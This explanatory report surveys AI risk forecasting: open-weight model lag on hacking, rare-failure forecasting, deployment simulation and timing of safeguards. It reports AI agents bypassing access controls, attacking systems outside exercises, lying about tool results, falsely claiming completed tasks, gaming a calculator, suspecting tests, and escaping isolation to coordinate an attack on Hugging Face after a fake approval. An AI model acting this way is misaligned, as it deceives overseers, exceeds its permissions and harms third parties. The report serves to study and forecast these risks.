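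Defenders made some use of the time. Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI helped American agencies, local governments and allied countries sign up for its less restricted models. But most defenders had no access to Mythos Preview during the period meant for them, and the White House reportedly urged Anthropic on national security grounds not to offer it more widely.

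### Measuring the lag of open-weight models

To estimate how far open-weight models are behind, researchers match each one to the date when a closed model first scored as well on the same tests:

lag = date the open weights became public − date a closed model first reached that score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this to a general index of AI progress from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. No one had by 3 December, when the lag reached 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

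In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag about twice as long. It used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

The two estimates differ partly because they cover different skills and models. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 19 days after Epoch AI's estimate appeared. Raschka counts only closed models that were publicly available, which excludes Mythos Preview. Including restricted models could give a longer lag.

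It also matters whether the six-to-seven-month lag is counted back from the date of Epoch AI's estimate or from the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Counting from the estimate gives mid-March to mid-April. Counting from the release gives late January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In that case, GLM-5.3 was still short of Mythos on this index, and Anthropic's forecast for wide access looks better.

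Estimates for a single model, GLM-5.2, don't support the conclusion that open-weight models are further behind at hacking than at other things. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on both. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a third general estimate, from an older Artificial Analysis index.

| Tests | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
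| General index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| General tests (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Hacking tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Self-contained hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the best models in hacking than in general, but the figures from Epoch AI and Raschka suggest the opposite. AISI's two hacking results differ by almost three months. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan, though both abilities matter in a real attack.

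Open-weight models tend to lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of eight to ten months where the questions were private and four to six months where they were public. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so a short lag on a well-known test is weak evidence that an open-weight model is just as useful for new problems. Similar caution applies to GLM-5.3. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, but Epoch AI's broader index puts it more than half a year behind.

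A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the closed models are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open-weight models reach a given time horizon about 4.4 months after closed models, and that the closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months. At those rates, the best closed model can complete tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can. If closed models began to double every three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 2.8. Defenders with access to closed models would then have a larger advantage, but they would still have only about 4.4 months before open-weight models reached the same horizon.

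### From a lag to an access date

A forecaster can turn a crossing date into an access date by adding the lag:

date of wide access = date of crossing + lag

Mythos Preview offers a test of this. In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking. Counting from 7 April, that gives a date between August and November, and GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August. But that estimate wasn't available in April. AISI's measurements from 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, which pointed to October 2026 at the earliest, as did Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic's lower figure was reasonable on the evidence from 2025, but the lag had since shortened. AISI also warned that its new estimate could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos.

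The same calculation also works for newer capabilities. With its safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, available by September 2026, can take over the hardest of AISI's simulated networks. If open-weight models lag by three to seven months, one would be able to do the same between December 2026 and April 2027. An organisation that began a year-long security programme on 1 December 2026, when AISI published the result, would finish at least seven months after such a model arrived.

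For a capability that no model has yet, both the date when the first model reaches it and the lag before access becomes wide are uncertain. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a model reaches the capability within six months and a 50% chance that one does within 14. With the same lag of three to seven months, the middle estimate for wide access is month 17 to 21. A cautious planner might combine the six-month date with the shortest lag and prepare for month 9. The chance of wide access by then is probably below 10%, because it requires both an early first model and a short lag.

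The published lags can also be too short, because they usually count from a closed model's release, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for two months before release, those two months are also part of the time between a model crossing a capability threshold and wide access to that capability, but only the company and the people it tells can use them to prepare.

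### What can change the lag

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average general lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag looks stable, but several things could change it quickly.

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes many answers, so restricting a model to 40 organisations also makes it harder to copy this way. Lags measured on models that anyone can pay to use may therefore underestimate how long rivals would take to match a restricted one.

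In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, argues that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is evidence against the strong form of this claim, at least for general tests. Theft could remove the lag altogether. Someone who stole a model's weights would have its capabilities as soon as the copying finished, and defenders might not know that they had no time left to prepare.

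Falling costs widen access even after a capability is public. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, a criminal group could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Hardware also limits access, because the largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. If that holds for hacking, people could first run a Mythos-like model on rented specialised computers, and some months later run one at home.

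The developer of an open-weight model can also choose what the model is good at. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. With Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. CAISI found Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

Anyone with the weights can train the model further on the missing material, so the removal may only delay misuse. Still, Moonshot's decision shows why using a general lag to forecast a particular danger may give the wrong date. The developer of the open-weight model that leads on general tests may have deliberately limited the skill that danger depends on.

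### A limited time to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". AISI calls much the same thing "preparation time". The argument is that falling costs eventually put a capability within almost everyone's reach, so society should treat restricted access as temporary and use the time to fix software, train staff and build defences that will still work when everyone has the capability. Defenders can use the new model for this before attackers have anything comparable, as Glasswing's participants did.

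On this view, the forecast lag is the time defenders have to prepare, but it may be too short. Software companies can fix a flaw in days or weeks, but a hospital that needs 18 months to replace its old systems gains little from a five-month lag. Slow work like this has to start before the first frontier model crosses the capability threshold, based on a forecast of when that will happen.

Fixing flaws can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page for an attacker to read files on their computer. So defenders who find thousands of flaws during the buffer also need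 to get the fixes to users before attackers can study them. Otherwise, a burst of fixes just as open-weight models catch up could make some users less safe for a while.

Z.ai objects to the restrictions themselves. According to a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few companies. Open-source developers write much of the software everyone depends on, and a buffer helps them only if they can use the tools during it. Widening access would protect more software, but each additional user could leak the tools or have them stolen.

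Others doubt that restrictions still achieve anything. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed in June with a warning from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which Uren took to mean that the agencies no longer believe they can keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users. That conclusion may have been premature, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2, then the leading open-weight model, significantly less capable at hacking than the best closed American models. It became much more plausible two months later, with GLM-5.3.

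Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, questioned whether the buffer had been necessary. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence of new harm and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and accepts that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and disruptive change in how companies maintain software. Lambert also points out that a flaw is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a hacker still has to get people to visit the right website.

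The quiet month is weak evidence about a leak in April, because defenders had by then had nearly five months to find and fix flaws. If the buffer worked, we would expect little harm. The October disclosures are just as hard to interpret, because a rise in reported vulnerabilities could mean that either attackers or defenders are finding more of them. The number of successful attacks and how quickly users install fixes would be better evidence of whether the buffer was long enough.

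## Risks that appear only when a model is widely used

A model can become more dangerous without changing, because more use gives its rare failures more chances to happen. If a model gives a harmful response to one query in ten million, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one, but a billion queries would produce about 100.

A model that passes every test can still produce many harmful responses when it is widely used. If 10,000 tests produce no harmful response, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate of harmful responses is below about three in 10,000. A rate just under that limit would mean almost 300,000 of them in a billion queries.

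The number of harmful responses that lead to harm grows with use, even though many users will ignore such responses. A risk tier that depends only on the model's capabilities does not change with use, so a developer could forecast exactly when a model will reach that tier without predicting when harm will occur.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

Developers can learn more from a test query by asking it many times. A model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it once, and a single test would almost certainly record a refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which allows a forecast for far more queries than anyone has tested:

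1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a small sample, for example 1,000 queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are. The highest of 1,000 is a one-in-1,000 score, the second highest is a two-in-1,000 score, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points, extend it to one in 100,000 or beyond, and convert the score back into a probability.

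The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for record floods and similar events. It is equivalent to

−ln Q(n) = C × n<sup>−k</sup>

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, and the fit gives C and k.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The left side of the formula then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when n rises tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold rise, one query in 10,000 will have a probability above about one in 460, and one in 100,000 will have a probability above about one in 60. A developer that had tested 1,000 queries and seen only refusals would have good reason to worry about a release that brings in 100,000.

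Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. The first was giving instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries. In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of a specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because this takes much less computation than collecting thousands of answers.

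The second was choosing misaligned actions, which go against what people want from the model. The model answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers generated 100,000 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model.

They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries influence the forecast as much as extreme ones. The table converts the average errors into factors, so a factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

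| What they forecast | Ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions: probability for the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Dangerous instructions: share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Dangerous instructions: chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 20 | 320 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts that cause one | 11 | 13,000 |

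The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 50, but most of the large misses involved probabilities that were tiny in both the forecast and the outcome. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the outcome in 72% of cases. The method's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

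The method's advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test sample had made the model more likely than not to choose the misaligned action, which is one of the cases that matter most. Its forecast for the worst prompt was then off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve. In a smaller experiment that used complete answers instead of one specific answer, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

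These experiments extended the line to at most 1,000 times as many queries as the sample contained. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones extends it a millionfold, which is twice as far on a logarithmic scale. In a related experiment, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew with the length of the extension. The line's slope also depends on only ten queries, so another sample of 1,000 could give a noticeably different forecast.

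Measuring a rare behaviour by repeated sampling takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling, which deliberately makes bad outputs more common and then corrects the estimate for this. According to a forum post, *Predicting rare LLM failures*, the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

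### Rehearsing a release with past conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI try to forecast how a model will behave in ordinary use instead of looking for the worst query. They take real ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last response and have the new model write another. A third model then checks the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate it finds is the forecast, and after release the researchers apply the same check to real conversations. A developer that has signed the EU Code must monitor its models after release, so it may already collect much of the data needed to score such forecasts.

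For GPT-5.4, the researchers improved the method after the model's release but finalized their forecasts before looking at the results. The table lists seven of the 20 rates per 100,000 responses, including those with the best and worst forecasts.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
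| Falsely claiming to have done the task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. That is accurate enough to plan with, and much better than the forecasts of most quantities in earlier sections. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted.

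The forecasts were also no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. Predicting no change was hard to beat in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament too. The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, but assuming no change can never alert it to an increase, whereas the simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple.

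Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. When Williams and colleagues removed these differences from the comparison, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. They have since corrected what they think was the main cause, so later forecasts may be better.

According to OpenAI, the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit could still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. The method is therefore better suited to harms that are individually modest but add up across many responses. For example, at the rate observed for GPT-5.4, a billion responses would include about 320,000 that encourage emotional dependence.

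### From a rate to a date

A developer that knows a model's failure rate and how fast its use is growing can calculate when failures will become too frequent, using the same doubling formula as for time horizons. Suppose a model handles 20 million relevant queries a month and fails on one in ten million, so the developer expects two failures a month. Its staff can investigate 100 a month. If use doubles every six months, failures will exceed that number after 6 × log₂(100/2) ≈ 34 months. If use doubles every four months, this will take about 23 months.

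If use doubles every six months, a rate 1.5 times the forecast brings the date forward by three and a half months. A rate 21 times the forecast, as with calculator hacking, brings it forward by 26 months, to month 8. The usage forecast can also be wrong. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey expected AI companies to have about half the revenue they actually had at the end of 2025, and a similar error in the number of queries would bring the date forward by about six months.

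For a very severe harm, the first event is the one that matters. If events are independent, the chance of at least one by month t is

1 − e<sup>−E</sup>, where E = rate × queries a month now × (d ÷ ln 2) × (2<sup>t/d</sup> − 1)

Here E is the expected number of events up to month t, and d is the doubling time of use in months. If the failure rate is one in a billion and use starts at the same 20 million queries a month and doubles every six months, the chance of a first event reaches 10% in month 4, 50% in month 14 and 90% in month 23. A developer could use these percentiles like those for a risk tier. However, the EU Code doesn't require such an estimate, because its timelines concern when a future model will pass the next tier, and here the model stays the same.

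### When past queries are a poor guide

All these calculations assume that future queries will resemble past ones, which seems roughly true for ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues also ran their simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private conversations. That difference is small for data about two years old, especially since, as OpenAI points out, people who volunteer their chats probably leave out more sensitive uses.

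Rates of misbehaviour can change a lot while the model stays the same. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may be due to OpenAI changing the model's instructions, but a developer that measures a rate in one week should not assume it will hold for a year.

New tools are a more serious problem, because they create situations that older conversations can't contain. No one could have found calculator hacking in chats from before ChatGPT had a browser. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

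Attackers also adapt, which Jones and colleagues did not study. Someone who finds a query that works once in 60 tries has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once if they send it 100 times, and they can then post it online for others to use. The developer's forecast would have counted that query as one among 100,000.

Long tasks give a model many more chances to fail. If an agent does something dangerous in one action out of 100,000, a task of 1,000 actions has about a 1% chance of including a dangerous action. Simulating such tasks is difficult because the results of each action depend on files and websites that keep changing, and a developer can't safely let an untested model act on real systems. OpenAI has another AI model simulate the results of each action, using copies of the original files and records of past actions. When a judge was shown a real task and a simulated one and had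 to pick the real one, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart.

The simulation was less convincing for a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a trial on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The judge mistook simulated tasks for real ones 42.6% of the time, and in 9.6% of the simulated tasks Astra's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test. Astra committed 34 serious violations, such as bypassing access controls without permission, while its predecessor committed 73. Neither model acted as part of a broader harmful plan. With no such cases in 54,218 tasks, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about one in 18,000, so a million tasks could still include about 55 cases.

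Small changes in instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In an AISI test reported in the same system card, Astra worked on hacking exercises in a simulated environment. It attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A forecast based on careful instructions could therefore be 30 times too low for users who write less careful ones.

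### Agents that influence one another

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 violated a more basic assumption, that each agent behaves independently. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

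In the incident described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent's chance of misbehaving depended on what other agents wrote. One agent hesitated because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, but it went ahead after another agent posted an approval that neither had the authority to give. A test of the first agent alone might have shown good behaviour. Some other agents saw the same discussions and refused to take part.

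Multiplying a per-agent rate by the number of agents fails when agents can influence each other, because the rate rises with the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. A developer that tests 100 agents separately has a 1% chance of seeing one do so. Among 30,000 agents, about three should start a board, and there is a 95% chance that at least one will. Once a board exists, other agents only have to find it to join. The developer would have forecast three agents leaving messages that no other agent reads, when more than a thousand could end up working together.

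More tests of single agents would probably not have helped much, because the situations that led to the attack were common. Of the 898 exercises, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%), and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Any random sample would have included many of them, but separate runs would not have included the other agents.

The incident also shows that a rate can depend heavily on the surrounding software. In later tests, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The rate from the evaluation would therefore have been far too high for ChatGPT. In the earlier example, where use doubles every six months, a 100-fold error in the rate moves the forecast date by about 40 months.

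Nobody had used either forecasting method to predict the attack, and neither was designed for it. Jones and colleagues studied answers to separate queries, and the chat simulation regenerates one response at a time. The first warning came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know the board existed.

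A developer could test for this kind of risk by running the same tasks with groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and comparing the rate of misbehaviour per agent. If the rate rises with group size, a forecast that assumes a constant rate will be too low. The test would need much stronger isolation than OpenAI had in July, because the attack that month also began as a test.

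## Acting before a threshold is reached

A forecast helps only if somebody acts on it in time. Starting work on a safeguard early costs money, and the danger may arrive later than expected or never. But starting late leaves people unprotected. Since early 2025, several AI developers have had to decide when to start based on uncertain forecasts.

### Comparing the lead time with the forecast

The invented developer in the section on the EU Code expected to pass its next cyber tier in month 14, with 10th and 90th percentiles of months 6 and 30. Suppose it needs a safeguard that takes nine months to build. If the probability rises in a straight line between the percentiles, it grows by 5 percentage points a month from month 6 to month 14, and by 2.5 points a month after that. The chance that the developer passes the tier before the safeguard is ready is then

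starting now (ready in month 9): 10% + 3 × 5% = 25%

starting in month 6 (ready in month 15): 50% + 1 × 2.5% = 52.5%

Waiting six months doubles the chance that the safeguard will be late. It also roughly quadruples the expected time people go unprotected after the crossing, from about 0.8 months to about 3.2, if we spread the first 10% of probability evenly over the first six months.

Waiting until month 6 makes more sense if the developer expects better evidence by then, such as the result of a laboratory trial. If it learns only that the crossing hasn't happened yet, it will have ruled out just the earliest 10% of possibilities, and its chance of being late will still be 47%.

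Whether to start now also depends on what an early start costs. Weather forecasters have long used a cost-loss rule for such decisions: a council should grit its roads if this costs less than the accidents it can expect to prevent. For the safeguard, the rule is to start now if

reduction in the chance of being late × loss from being late > extra cost of starting now

The table shows what happens to the first term if progress is twice or half as fast as the developer forecast.

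| Percentiles for the crossing | Late if it starts now | Late if it starts in month 6 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 3, 7 and 15 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Months 6, 14 and 30 (the forecast) | 25% | 52.5% | 27.5 points |
| Months 12, 28 and 60 | 7.5% | 17.5% | 10 points |

Suppose that being late would cause $100 million of harm on average, and that starting now instead of in month 6 costs an extra $10 million. On the original forecast, starting now prevents $27.5 million of expected harm, so it is worth the extra cost. It is also worthwhile if progress is twice as fast, and breaks even if progress is half as fast. A developer can therefore act sensibly on a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of two, as long as the safeguard is cheap compared with the harm. If the extra cost were $20 million and progress were half as fast, starting now would cost more than the expected harm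 it prevented.

The rule changes if the developer can undo its decision. Suppose the safeguard costs $2 million a month to run. If the developer can switch it off after six months because tests show that the tier is still far away, the false alarm costs $12 million. If a ten-year contract or a law that is hard to repeal keeps the safeguard in place, the false alarm costs $240 million. A much weaker forecast can therefore justify the reversible decision. When an action is irreversible, waiting for better evidence is also valuable because it keeps both choices open.

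The harm is often irreversible (a company can't recall a stolen model, for example), which strengthens the case for reversible precautions. A developer can also build a safeguard early and switch it on later, which removes most of the lead time without imposing it on users before it's needed.

### Anthropic's safeguards for biology

Anthropic's safety policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged that the model was far enough below this threshold not to need them. But *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic expected future models to approach or pass the threshold soon, so it decided to apply the safeguards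 to its next top model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

Claude Opus 4 came out with the new safeguards three months later. Filters check users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, which makes it harder to copy something as large as a model unnoticed.

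Anthropic had rehearsed by putting the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paying outsiders to try to get past them. It also limited the burden of the new safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, did not need them because it had not come close to the tier. The filters required only moderate extra computation, and vetted customers could get exemptions if the filters blocked legitimate work. Anthropic also kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the tier.

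The forecast that models would soon come near the tier was right, but it is unclear whether Opus 4 passed it. In a February 2026 review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. The Active Site trial, which found that models from mid-2025 gave beginners little practical benefit, suggests that the safeguards may have come before they were needed. They were still a reasonable precaution given the evidence in May 2025, since Anthropic found that they worked in practice at a reasonable cost to the company.

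Anthropic's rules at the time also made early action more likely. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. According to a footnote, there might be a long period when Anthropic could not rule out a danger but the model was not yet demonstrably close to the threshold. The rule produces false alarms by design, so that the company can act without waiting for proof of danger.

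### Anthropic's informal forecasts and what replaced them

The same policy required Anthropic to forecast informally, after each full round of tests, how much better the model would do on the same tests by the next round, given more training and better ways of using it. A new round was due when effective compute had grown fourfold or when six months of improvements in using the models had accumulated. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months, so the forecasts usually had to cover about half a year.

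Forecasting as far as the next evaluation round is sensible, because the company can safely wait if a model is below a tier today and staff expect it to stay below until then. However, Anthropic described the underlying questions as open research problems, and hoped to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk. It was already using the tiers to decide which safeguards a model needed, but the forecasts meant to give advance notice were still experimental.

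In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced two public documents instead. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, assess the danger from current models and the safeguards against it. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safeguards and research that Anthropic intends to complete. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps both.

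A company's roadmap gives the dates by which it hopes to be ready. Judging whether the work will finish in time also requires a forecast of when the company will need to be ready. The roadmap's goals are non-binding, and some are easy to meet. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how long it should keep data. Neither result shows whether its security will be good enough when a more dangerous model arrives.

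### Warnings from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In June 2025, OpenAI gave its first major public warning that it expected upcoming models to reach the "high" level of biological capability in its safety policy. It described the safeguards it was preparing, including training models to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users and working with biosecurity experts. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having reached that level. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, so the decision did not establish that its forecast was correct.

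OpenAI based its December 2025 warning about hacking on a clearer trend. Its models' scores on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach the "high" level for cybersecurity, and prepared stronger monitoring and a programme to give defenders better access. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached that level, again as a precaution. Outside tests gave better support for this caution in the spring, when AISI found that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release.

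Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability, so that a model should trigger the alert before it, or a successor, reaches that level. The company's original safety framework, from 2024, aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. In mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyber attacks. Google DeepMind thought a revised model might reach the dangerous level within a few months, and sped up its work on safeguards.

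In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had still not reached the level that an earlier alert had warned about. The alert therefore came at least five months before any crossing, which is enough warning if safeguards take about that long to prepare. But Google DeepMind had said only that a crossing was possible and gave no probability, so nobody can score the forecast.

Anthropic and OpenAI warned of higher risk only one to three months before they applied new safeguards. That was enough time for them because they had already been working on the safeguards, but it was much too little for slower organisations, such as hospitals.

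### The six-week training delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been calling for slower AI development since September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop but argues that companies need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He also announces that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, primarily to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. He stresses that no incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement.

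OpenAI's pause in training earlier in the year was a reaction to an incident that had already happened. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the pause.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in a model from the AI Futures Project, which made the *AI 2027* forecasts. Lifland suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. Research at Anthropic continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

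The two assessments measure different things, as the earlier example shows. If the hypothetical developer's safeguard takes nine months and only its next trained model can pass the tier, delaying that model by six weeks cuts the chance that the safeguard is late from 25% to about 18%. If continuing research could also lead to the crossing, and the delay postpones it by only two or three days, the chance falls by less than half a percentage point. The delay could therefore help Anthropic protect one model while barely changing when the world has to deal with the capability. It would change that date even less if rivals didn't slow down.

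Anthropic also announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei wants a law that initially sets this waiting period at 60 to 90 days. The table gives estimates of the delay if developers applied the wait to each new model while AI was speeding up its own development.

| Waiting period | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
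|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI can do nearly all office work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | AI can do nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

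In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their results agree fairly well with Lifland's, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model. If that model's estimate of how much AI speeds up research is wrong, all the figures in the table will be wrong.

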